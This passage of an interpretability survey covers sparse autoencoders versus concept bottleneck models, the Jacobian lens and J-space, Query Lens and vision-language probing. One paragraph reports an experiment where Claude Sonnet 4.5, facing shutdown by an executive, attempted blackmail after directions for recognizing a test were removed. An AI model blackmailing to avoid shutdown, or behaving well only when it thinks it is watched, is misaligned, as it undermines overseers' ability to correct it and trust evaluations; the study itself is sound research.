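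This is SpLiCE's optimization with a named direction in place of a picture and SAE directions in place of words.

### Five measures and their blind spots

Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. In the example, "whiskers" has a squared length of 0.80, and the SAE rebuilds all of it. "Green eyes" has a squared length of 1, and the SAE rebuilds 0.64 of it. Coverage is therefore 1.44/1.80 = 0.80. Long directions dominate this measure. Making the whiskers direction ten times longer would raise coverage to 0.996, even though the SAE would recover "green eyes" no better. High coverage also doesn't mean that the SAE has a direction for each concept. An SAE with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) can rebuild (1, 0) exactly by adding half of each, although both are 45 degrees away from it.

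Sparsity here is the number of SAE directions used to reconstruct a named direction, which is two for "whiskers" and one for "green eyes". "Green eyes" has the lower count but the worse reconstruction, so the count means little without the reconstruction error. In their tables, Rocchi and colleagues use "sparsity" for a different quantity, the share of SAE directions that are inactive for a typical picture.

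Geometric alignment takes the absolute correlation between each SAE direction and the most similar CBM direction, then averages these values over the whole SAE dictionary. This penalizes an SAE for finding anything beyond the labels. On CUB's bird photographs, the CBM had 168 concepts and the standard SAE on ResNet-50 had 4,096 directions. An untrained SAE scored 0.063, and replacing 168 of its directions with exact copies of the named ones would raise the average only to about 0.10. The trained SAE scored 0.099, which could mean that it recovered the labelled concepts almost perfectly or that all its directions improved slightly.

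Activation alignment applies the same comparison to coefficients over a set of pictures. It measures whether an SAE direction and a named concept are active on the same pictures, so a direction for water could match "webbed feet". It also misses concepts that the SAE spreads over several directions.

Regression predictability, or R², allows for such spreading. It is the share of the variation in the CBM's scores explained by a linear regression on all the SAE's coefficients. Rocchi and colleagues prove that it can equal 1 while activation alignment is close to zero. In their construction, every SAE coefficient is the sum of all the concepts plus a small extra amount of one concept. With 100 independent concepts and an extra weight of 0.1, the regression recovers every concept exactly, but no coefficient has a correlation above 0.11 with any concept.

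R² can also reach 1 through overfitting. CUB has fewer than 6,000 pictures in each of its training and test sets, and a regression with more inputs than examples can fit almost any target values. With ResNet-50, R² was 0.95 for 4,096 directions and 1.0000 for 8,192. With DINOv2, it reached 1.0000 at 6,144. This suggests that the researchers fitted and scored the regression on the same pictures.

### Why containment needs a limit on sparsity

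Two directions in a plane enclose at most half of it, but three can cover all of it if they point away from each other like the spokes of a wheel. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) gives the general formula, due to Wendel. For N random directions in d dimensions, the chance that their cone leaves any part of the space uncovered is

(1 / 2ᴺ⁻¹) × Σ C(N − 1, i), for i from 0 to d − 1,

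where C(N − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N − 1. This equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 coin tosses. In a plane, it is 0.75 for three directions, 0.5 for four and 0.02 for ten.

The chance is one half when N = 2d, a threshold that *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) also derives from Wendel's work. In high dimensions, the chance rises abruptly around this point. For ResNet-50's representation, which has 2,048 dimensions, the formula gives 3,900 random directions less than a 0.1% chance of covering the whole space, and 4,300 more than a 99.9% chance. The cone of a dictionary with 4,300 random directions would therefore almost certainly contain every named concept, even without any training.

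Limiting how many directions can be combined removes this advantage. Among 4,096 random directions, the closest to a given concept has a cosine of about 0.08 with it, and the ten best together rebuild only about 5% of its squared length. A dictionary that has learned the concept can rebuild nearly all of it with one or two. The limit also reflects how an SAE works. For example, a TopK SAE that allows 20 active directions cannot output a combination of 400. An SAE's reconstructions lie in what Bhalla and colleagues call a sparse non-negative span in their study of manifolds.

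Like those of random dictionaries, the cones of trained dictionaries can be wide for uninteresting reasons. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* cites evidence that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. For example, the cone of a dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) covers a quarter of the plane, and including (−1, 0) as a third direction widens it to half.

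### Trained and untrained dictionaries

Rocchi and colleagues tested three frozen encoders, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, on CUB and ImageNet. The CBMs reached 70% to 84% accuracy on CUB and 78% to 80% on ImageNet. In the most informative experiment, on CUB with ResNet-50, they replaced first the SAE and then the CBM with an untrained one.

| Models compared | Coverage | R² | Agreement on top concepts (F1) |
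|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE, trained CBM | 0.248 | 0.957 | 0.092 |
| Untrained SAE, trained CBM | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.060 |
| Trained SAE, untrained CBM | 0.098 | 0.707 | 0.011 |

The last column matches each SAE direction to its most correlated CBM concept and compares the strongest concepts for each picture.

Untrained SAEs had by far the highest coverage with all three encoders and both datasets, between 0.65 and 0.91, while coverage for trained SAEs was below 0.3. Rocchi and colleagues say this is because random directions are more spread out. The median distance between two directions was 1.4142 in the untrained SAE, which corresponds to a right angle, and 1.3900 in one trained on CUB.

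That difference corresponds to a cosine of only 0.034. If it comes from a component that all the directions share, however, that component has a length of √0.034, or 0.18, while a random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has only 0.02 along any given axis. Nearly all the trained directions would then point to the same side of the space, and their cone would miss at least half of it.

By Wendel's formula, an untrained SAE of this size should cover nearly everything with no limit on the number of directions. The penalty presumably lowered coverage. But even coverage of 0.65 would take hundreds of random directions, so the penalty was too mild to enforce the sparse recovery that the hypothesis requires.

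The trained SAE has the highest R², but by a modest margin. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similarly small difference with probes that used five SAE directions. SAEs with some weights frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones.

The last row of the table is better evidence for the hypothesis. The same trained cone covers 25% of the CBM's directions but only 10% of arbitrary ones, so the comparison doesn't depend on how wide the cone is. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that the human labels matter, but training on any labels moves a CBM's weights towards patterns in the data, and the SAE has learned those patterns too. Training a CBM on shuffled concept labels would show how much of the difference comes from the labels' meaning.

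Which type of SAE scores best also depends on the measure and the comparison. In one comparison on CUB with ResNet-50, BatchTopK and Archetypal SAEs had the highest coverage, at 0.66 and 0.55. In another, on the same data and encoder, the plain SAE with a sparsity penalty had a coverage of 0.83 and BatchTopK had 0.63. An SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks directions one at a time, had a coverage of 0.82 in the second comparison but the lowest R², 0.51.

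### The effect of sparsity and dictionary size

To test the effect of sparsity, Rocchi and colleagues varied the share of directions that a TopK SAE could use for each picture. These are the results on ImageNet, for dictionaries four times as large as the representation.

| Active directions | ResNet-50: coverage | ResNet-50: geometric alignment | DINOv2: coverage | DINOv2: geometric alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
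| 0.12% | 0.050 | 0.115 | 0.008 | 0.177 |
| 0.5% | 0.720 | 0.122 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| 1.2% | 0.937 | 0.126 | 0.526 | 0.078 |
| 5% | 0.965 | 0.101 | 0.893 | 0.073 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.093 | 0.923 | 0.074 |

Coverage rises steeply and then levels off, while geometric alignment mostly falls. Rocchi and colleagues recommend an intermediate range, which they write as 0.01–0.05%. But their tables give the values as fractions, so the range is 1% to 5%.

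For ResNet-50's 8,192 directions, that is 82 to 410 active concepts per picture, far too many for a readable explanation. CFM, which has the same number of directions, uses about 12 per patch. The range may also make results less reproducible, since both studies of language models found less overlap between runs when more directions were active. Untrained dictionaries also have high coverage, so a rise in coverage doesn't by itself show that an SAE has recovered more concepts.

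Larger dictionaries also had higher coverage. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, coverage was 0.03 when the dictionary was the same size as the representation, and 0.17, 0.71 and 0.94 when it was two, four and eight times as large. Rocchi and colleagues put the best size at about three times that of the representation and say that coverage levels off beyond it, but in this setting coverage was still rising between four and eight times.

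The share of active directions stayed at 0.5% in this test, so each doubling of the dictionary also doubled the number of active directions. Comparing dictionaries with similar numbers of active directions partly separates the effect of dictionary size from the effect of that number. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 98 active directions out of 8,192 gave a coverage of 0.937, and 82 out of 16,384 also gave 0.937. On CUB, the coverages were 0.77 and 0.79. For ResNet-50, most of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from the number of active directions.

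Klotz and colleagues control for dictionary size more carefully. They found that larger untrained SAEs match human labels better, so they subtract the untrained score at each size. With CLIP on CUB, the corrected score peaked at 256 directions for Matryoshka SAEs, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. For TopK, the response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and fell sharply beyond it. All the SAEs scored well below linear probes, so their directions recover only part of the attribute information in the embedding.

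### Detectors and components

Coverage can be low even when the SAE and the CBM are both exactly right. An SAE direction is a component that a concept adds to the representation, whereas a CBM direction is a detector that the model multiplies by the representation to get a score. A good detector has to cancel the contributions of other concepts, so it can point in a different direction from the component for the same concept.

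Suppose whiskers add (1, 1) to a representation and fur adds (0, 1). A perfect SAE has these two directions. A picture with an amount p of whiskers and q of fur has the representation (p, p + q). The detector (1, 0) gives p, and the detector (−1, 1) gives q. Both detectors lie outside the SAE's cone, and coverage is only 0.5, although the SAE's coefficients and the CBM's scores agree for every picture.

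ResNet-50's pooled representation has no negative numbers, so the directions that rebuild it are probably mostly positive, but detectors need negative weights. Random directions have as many negative entries as positive ones, so they can be combined into such detectors more easily. This could also contribute to the untrained SAEs' advantage.

A fairer comparison would use the difference between the average representations of pictures with and without a concept. In the example, if fur is equally common in both groups, this difference for whiskers is (1, 1), which matches the SAE's direction exactly.

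### Human labels as a partial reference

Rocchi and colleagues present the CBM as a partial reference, not as ground truth. Its labels come from people for CUB, but from a vision-language model for the 3,545 ImageNet concepts. In both datasets, all pictures of a class share the same labels, so agreement may partly reflect the class leakage described in the previous section.

The scores also depend on the list of concepts. In a test with pictures of huskies and wolves, Rocchi and colleagues kept one SAE fixed and reduced the CBM's list from 70 concepts to 35 and then 10. Coverage fell from 0.71 with the full list to 0.57 with either shorter list. The way the CBM is trained also affects the scores. On CUB, a TopK SAE's coverage was 0.12 when the concept layer was trained separately from the classifier and 0.18 when the two were trained together, though the ranking of SAE types stayed much the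 same.

A mismatch may come from gaps in the labels. CUB's attributes describe the colours, shapes and patterns of birds, so an SAE direction for open water would match none of them well, even if the classifier relied on it to recognize ducks. The husky and wolf list includes settings such as "suburb" and "open country", which let the researchers see that the two animals appear against different backgrounds. A list limited to anatomy would have left the directions for these backgrounds without a match.

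When the two models agree, the dictionary is more plausible to people because it contains distinctions that people also make. But none of the measures uses the original classifier's output. The SAE and the CBM could both find wing stripes because the encoder represents them clearly, even if the classifier head gives them no weight. To test whether the network uses the stripes, one could remove the SAE directions that reconstruct the named direction and check whether the original predictions change more than when one removes the same number of other, similarly active directions.

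## The Jacobian lens: word directions inside language models

The Jacobian lens starts from the original network's output, which the comparison of SAEs with CBMs did not use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to give each entry in a language model's vocabulary a direction inside the model. Moving a representation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some later point.

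### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get a score for each possible next token.

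The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix W_U to the residual stream of an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Nostalgebraist (2020). The lens works well in late layers, but in earlier ones the model may represent a spider along a different direction from the one it uses to write "spider", and the top tokens are often meaningless.

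The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference. Suppose one changes the residual stream h slightly at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at position t and at later positions t′. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

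J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over passages and positions with t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h, the Jacobian lens computes J_ℓh, normalizes it and multiplies the result by W_U. Apart from the normalization, a token's score is the dot product of h with that token's row of W_U J_ℓ, and this row is the token's direction.

This example uses two-number vectors, two passages and two words. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "web". The table shows how much each word's score changes per unit change in the activation.

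| Number changed | Word | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "spider" | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| First | "web" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | "spider" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | "web" | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The effects that depend on the passage cancel, leaving the direction (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "web". For the activation (0.1, 0.9), the Jacobian lens gives "spider" a score of 0.9 and "web" 0.1, while the logit lens gives "spider" 0.1 and "web" 0.9.

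Later positions matter because a model often needs a concept long before it writes the word for it. After "the animal that spins webs", the next word is unlikely to be "spider", but the model may need the concept of a spider to finish the sentence.

The tuned lens, an older alternative, trains a linear map from each layer to the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip intermediate steps. On a question that required identifying Mars and then its colour, the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, but the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. A trained map can use any early hint that predicts the answer, while the Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures only the effect of changing the activation.

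On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens found the concept more reliably than either alternative, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. Averaging over 10 passages was enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all non-negative combinations of at most k word directions, where k is usually no more than 25. They limit k because combinations of unlimited word directions could produce essentially any activation. The J-space is a collection of concept cones, one for each choice of k words. SpLiCE decomposes CLIP embeddings in a similar way, but takes its directions from a text encoder.

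Even with the limit on k, an activation can have more than one decomposition. Suppose "whale" has the direction (1, 0), "fish" has (0.8, 0.6), "ocean" has (0.6, 0.8) and "boat" has (0, 1). The activation (1.4, 1.4) then equals both "fish" + "ocean" and 1.4 × "whale" + 1.4 × "boat". Both combinations use two words and reconstruct the activation exactly. In practice, the search algorithm, gradient pursuit, picks one combination, so the list of words depends partly on the algorithm.

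To estimate how many words are active at once, the researchers added word directions until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The median number of words was about 25 in the middle layers and near zero in the first third of the network. At the median number, the word directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

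Word directions also capture little of the representation of a single concept. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best 16 word directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance. A list of words therefore leaves out most of an activation, but the part it describes could still matter a great deal to the output.

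### Swapping one word for another

To test this, the researchers exchange the amounts of two words in an activation. If V has the directions of "spider" and "ant" as its columns, the edit is

c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and σ swaps the two numbers in c. An activation of 3 × "spider" + 0.5 × "ant" + r, with r at right angles to both directions, becomes 0.5 × "spider" + 3 × "ant" + r.

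Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". After the swap it answers "6", although neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the answer. If the direction for "spider" worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

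The same direction can also affect answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 succeeded for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Swaps tended to fail where the original word's direction was only weakly active. The model may represent small numbers along directions that don't match their tokens, or may calculate with them outside the J-space.

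These swaps show that word directions can change an answer, but other directions might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore obtained concept vectors without using the lens and split each into a named part, built from word directions, and a remainder. They swapped each part separately. In the reporting task, the model selects an item, such as a sport, and names it, and a swap succeeds if the new item is among the model's top five answers. In the two-step task, a swap succeeds only if the new answer ranks first.

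| What they swapped | Reporting an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions | 88% | 60% |
| Named part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the named part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The named part accounts for only about 10% to 15% of the variance in the two-step vectors but has more than twice the effect of the remainder. This is stronger evidence than the reporting result, because word directions are defined by their effect on what the model writes, so they should influence which item it names. The researchers also rescaled the edits in the reporting task to equal size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the rescaling strengthens it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The reporting result therefore shows that the named part has more effect per unit of length, but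 not that it has more effect at its natural size.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the last row that the remainder affects the answer mostly by changing the named part in later layers. That is plausible, but holding the named part fixed also keeps the original concept's name in every later layer, which could override any direct effect the remainder has on the answer.

The Jacobian lens paper likens the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a shared store that many processes can use. The swap experiments support the narrower claim that several computations can use the same named direction.

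### Concepts the model uses without their names

A word can be readable in an activation even when the model doesn't use it for a particular task. In one experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout at similar rates in all these tasks. The results followed the same pattern across eight passages.

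The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked for the width of a line, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Changing the forties to sixties in the activations then changed the answer to "65", but the same edit had no effect on where the model broke lines. The network evidently tracks line width in a form that the lens doesn't detect, so a word's absence from the readout is poor evidence that the concept is absent from the network.

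A word's presence in the readout can also mislead, because the readout can reflect what the model has been told to think about even when the model's representation of the text itself is unchanged. When the researchers showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the function was written in Python, "Python" rose sharply in the readout, but a probe for the code's actual language, with its J-space component removed, barely moved. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense raised the output of a tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the readout's list of words.

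### Removing the strongest words

Each swap tests one pair of words. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers. They left in the directions for the ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the answer.

Modifying the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a given text. The modified model's translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets were worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its own text.

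The researchers also removed word directions in a test where an AI assistant discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Without the removal, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and its written reasoning called the situation a test in 71% of runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the reasoning called it a test in only 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

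Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognizing the test had helped to prevent blackmail. An outside reviewer suggested a simpler explanation. The removed directions make the model write words such as "test", so without them it can't write "this is a test" and then read that sentence later in its own reasoning. Banning such words from the output without changing the activations would show how much of the effect comes from the missing text.

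### Concepts that take more than one token

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and "blackmail" as the fragment "black". The available names depend on how a model's developers divided text into tokens. Researchers outside Anthropic who built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, found single Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readouts of ambiguous sentences. Subtracting those tokens' directions made the model worse at working out the context, though these results are preliminary. English has no single token for that phrase, so the lens could fail to name a similar state in an English-language model.

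Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. For the template lens, Claude writes short passages that each stop just before a given word, for about 12,700 common words. If μ_w is the average activation at the end of the passages for word w, its direction is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and λ is a small constant. This direction separates contexts that lead to the word from those that lead to others. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which swapping the names' first tokens could not do. The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as they grew longer.

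However, the template lens learns from what precedes a word, not from the effect of changing an activation. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the final answer too early. It also requires choosing the vocabulary in advance.

The oracle lens removes that restriction by training a model to propose phrases whose directions together reconstruct an activation. At one point in the blackmail test, its phrases included "blackmail him by revealing". A phrase can preserve relations between concepts, which a list of words loses. But the oracle lens needs two additional trained models. After rescaling to give all directions equal variance, its phrases explained on average only 31% of the activations' variance.

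### How far the directions match the model's own

The Qwen team computed its lens from just 25 passages and reproduced several of the main experiments. But on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the argument from timing may be weaker for that model.

The outside reviewer found the evidence for named intermediate steps convincing, especially in planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic. But the reviewer thought the word directions only roughly approximated the model's own directions. There is no reason to expect exactly one concept per token, and an average over unrelated passages will be noisy. The reviewer thought the lens was more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

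Gurnee and colleagues also call the lens approximate. They cannot make sense of some readouts, and one measurement suggests that better directions exist. In the early layers of the J-space's range, the next layer amplified the SAE directions closest to the J-space more strongly than it amplified the word directions.

### Query Lens: naming what activates a direction and what it promotes

Instead of creating directions from words, Lee and colleagues use derivatives to name directions that an SAE has already found. If v is an SAE direction at layer ℓ, their score for every vocabulary token is

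W_U (I + J_L) … (I + J_ℓ₊₁) v,

where each J is the Jacobian of one later part of the network, evaluated on a reference input. The I in each factor carries the direction forward unchanged, and the J adds that part's response to it. Keeping only the I terms gives the logit lens.

Query Lens also works backwards from an SAE's encoder weights to find which input tokens would activate the direction. Each method proposes 25 tokens, which are compared with two sets. The first set is the tokens that most strongly activate the direction in real text, and the second is the 25 tokens that the direction promotes most when it is strengthened. The input score is the share of the first set that the method proposed, and the output score is the share of the second.

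| Model | Input: logit lens | Input: Query Lens | Output: logit lens | Output: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The gain is large for inputs but small for outputs. Even at its best output score, Query Lens found only about 4 of the 25 most promoted tokens.

The tokens that Query Lens proposed as inputs scored below 2% as outputs on all three models. A direction may therefore need two names, one for what activates it and one for what it does. Some methods name a direction from the examples that activate it most, but such a name may reveal little about the direction's effect.

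### Lingtai: names as a measurement frame

Chen (2026), in *Lingtai*, makes a weaker claim for named directions. Chen collects 161 programming concepts from public code, gives each name to the model, and records the activation at the name's last token as an "anchor". As the model writes, each new activation h gets a similarity to every anchor c:

k = exp(−(2 − 2 cos(h, c))).

Chen treats the anchors as a fixed "measurement frame", in which the names help people read the coordinates but don't show that the model has a separate feature for each concept. The data support this caution. In one programming test, about 160 of the 161 anchors were active by one measure, rather than just a few relevant ones.

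The variance among the 161 similarities is more useful. On a set of programming problems, it was higher when the model was less certain about the next token, with an average rank correlation of 0.28 within problems. Random directions gave a correlation of 0.00, but the variance of the raw activations, which doesn't depend on any named directions, gave 0.39.

Shuffling the 161 names among the anchors would leave the variance unchanged, so this result isn't evidence that any individual name is correct. Anchors made from terms in an unrelated field would be a better control than random directions.

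Chen also tested whether the variance could predict that a program would fail. The variance had an AUROC of 0.619 when measured at the end of the prompt, slightly below the 0.642 for prompt length alone. It was no better than chance when measured at the point where failing programs first departed from the reference solution.

### Do word directions name what a model sees?

Many language models also accept images. A vision encoder turns an image into vectors for its patches, and the language model processes these alongside the text tokens. If a concept has the same direction in image patches and text tokens, we could also use a direction derived from a word to name visual content. Two studies of Google's Gemma 3 models seem to conflict on where in the network this happens.

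Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, started with a grey image and adjusted its pixels until its representation in Gemma 3 4B pointed in nearly the same direction as a word's. They then told GPT-5 the category, such as "animal", and asked it what the image showed. At layer 1 of 34, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, half of the activities and 70% of the seasons, compared with 25% for guessing among the four seasons. Without the category, it reliably recognized only animals.

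In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) derived two directions in Gemma 3 27B for each of 150 concepts, one from a picture and one from text. The text direction nearest to a picture direction belonged to the same concept in 4% of cases at layer 13 of 62 and in 67% at layer 53, compared with 0.7% by chance.

The difference in methods alone could produce the gap, though the different models may account for some of it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took their text directions from the last token of a prompt such as "Tell me about dog". In early layers, the model may not yet have passed much information about the dog to that token. Wybitul and colleagues used the tokens of the word itself for this reason. The 4% may therefore partly reflect how little information about the concept had reached the last token.

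The studies also address different questions. Suppose the word directions are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.8, 0.6) for "dog", and the image directions are (0.6, 0.8) for a cat and (0.28, 0.96) for a dog.

| Image | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Dog | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Searching for the image closest to "cat" finds the cat, even though "dog" is the nearest word to both images and labeling each image with its nearest word would get the cat wrong. Searching for the image closest to a word, as Wybitul and colleagues do, can therefore succeed even when the nearest word to an ordinary picture is often wrong.

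Their procedure also makes a match easier to get, because it gives more weight to the patches that already resemble the word, whereas Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues average all the patches. An image made to fit a word may also match it much better than a normal picture would.

The results are therefore compatible, because some visual features of a concept can align with its word from the first layer even if the word doesn't yet reliably name pictures of it. Repeating the nearest-direction test on the same model with the word's own tokens would show how much of the rise from 4% to 67% comes from the position of the text direction.

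Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what the model reports seeing. Adding an object's picture direction to the image tokens at layer 5 made the model report seeing that object in 62% of trials with a blank grey image. Such edits also worked at layer 21 but not at layers 29 or 37. Adding text directions to the image tokens didn't have this effect at any layer or strength tested. The close match at layer 53 comes well after the layers where editing the image tokens changed the report, so it isn't evidence that the model uses the text direction to recognize the object.

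The Jacobian lens does not require images and words to share directions. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, compute the Jacobian, which measures how a change to an image patch inside the vision encoder affects the language model's later output. Multiplying the average Jacobian by W_U gives each word a direction in the vision encoder's space. Before ranking tokens for an image, they subtract the average activation for a set of ordinary photographs, because otherwise nearly the same uninformative tokens rank highest for every image.

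Huang and Wang report that the readouts identify objects, colours and materials in individual patches, and that editing the corresponding directions can redirect answers that take several steps of reasoning. These results held across several families of open models. The edits generally worked better with a set of related tokens for each concept than with its name alone. The extra tokens may capture more of the concept, but they also allow a larger change to the activation, so a fair comparison would fix the size of the edit.

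This approach depends on a language model to produce the words. In an image classifier like ResNet-34, the same calculation could give directions only for the labels in its output, so it could find a direction for "cat" but not for "whiskers".

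## What frozen image encoders keep of a concept and what a readout misses

A picture of a red square beside a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square beside a red circle. Suppose an encoder describes each object with four numbers, one each for red, blue, square and circle.

| Picture | Square's location | Circle's location | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
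| Blue square, red circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The two pictures have different vectors at each location but identical averages, so no probe trained on the average, however flexible, could learn which picture contains the red square. Combining the vectors from all locations into one is called pooling, and matching each colour to its shape is called binding. A method that decomposes one pooled vector per picture would return "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" for both.

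Changing either the encoder or the readout could solve the problem. If the encoder had a fifth number for red squares, its average would be 0.5 for the first picture and 0 for the second. Or the readout could give the square's location a weight of 0.9 and the circle's a weight of 0.1. The pooled vectors would then be (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1), and the first number would show whether the square is red. This weighted readout uses the same encoder as the plain average, so a probe that fails on the plain average doesn't show that the encoder lacks the information.

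### Changing only the readout

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, kept the encoder frozen and compared four readouts. Their main encoder was SigLIP, which learns from captioned images as CLIP does and outputs 729 patch vectors of 1,152 numbers each. One readout averages all the patch vectors, and another uses the encoder's own summary vector. A third, the "oracle", averages only the vectors for patches that overlap the object in question, so it requires the object's location.

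The foveated readout, named after the part of the eye with the sharpest vision, has to find the object itself. It compares each patch vector xᵢ with a query vector q and computes

αᵢ = softmax(norm(xᵢ) · q / T),  z = Σ αᵢxᵢ,

where norm standardizes the patch vector and T controls how sharply the weights concentrate. Training adjusts q and a small classifier using only the correct answers, with no information about locations.

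In the main task, each picture shows one target among 10 to 50 other objects on a white canvas. The target is a circle or upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, which gives six possible labels. Other objects may share the target's colour or shape, but none combines one of the three colours with one of the two shapes. For each test picture, the researchers made up to five edited versions by swapping the target's colour, shape or both with those of other objects. These swaps keep the number of objects of each colour and shape the same, as in the red and blue example. A readout gets credit only if it labels both the original and the edited picture correctly.

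A second task is to tell whether the target is a circle or a triangle when all the shapes are black. The third uses photographs with two objects of the same kind and questions such as "What color is the above animal?" and "What color is the below animal?" For this task, a learned linear map turns the question's text embedding into the query.

| Task and encoder | Average | Summary vector | Foveated | Oracle |
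|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, SigLIP | 3.5% | 3.2% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
| Colour and shape, CLIP | 2.6% | 8.7% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Colour and shape, SigLIP 2 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Black shapes, SigLIP | 58.9% | 53.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| Photographs, SigLIP | 4.3% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 33.0% |
| Photographs, CLIP | 3.3% | 4.2% | 17.7% | 31.3% |
| Photographs, SigLIP 2 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 25.4% | 37.8% |

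Independent guessing would get both pictures right 2.8% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second, and both questions right 1% of the time in the third. With SigLIP, every readout labelled the target correctly at least 99.6% of the time when the target was the only object in the picture. The pooled vectors can therefore carry a colour and a shape, but they don't show which colour belongs to which shape in a crowded picture.

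### Why ordinary accuracy hid the failure

The plain average looked much better on single pictures. With SigLIP, it was right 66% of the time when there were 10 to 19 other objects and 45% of the time when there were 40 or more, compared with 17% for guessing. If its errors on the two pictures of a pair were independent, those accuracies would give a paired score of 20% to 43%, but the actual score was 3.5%.

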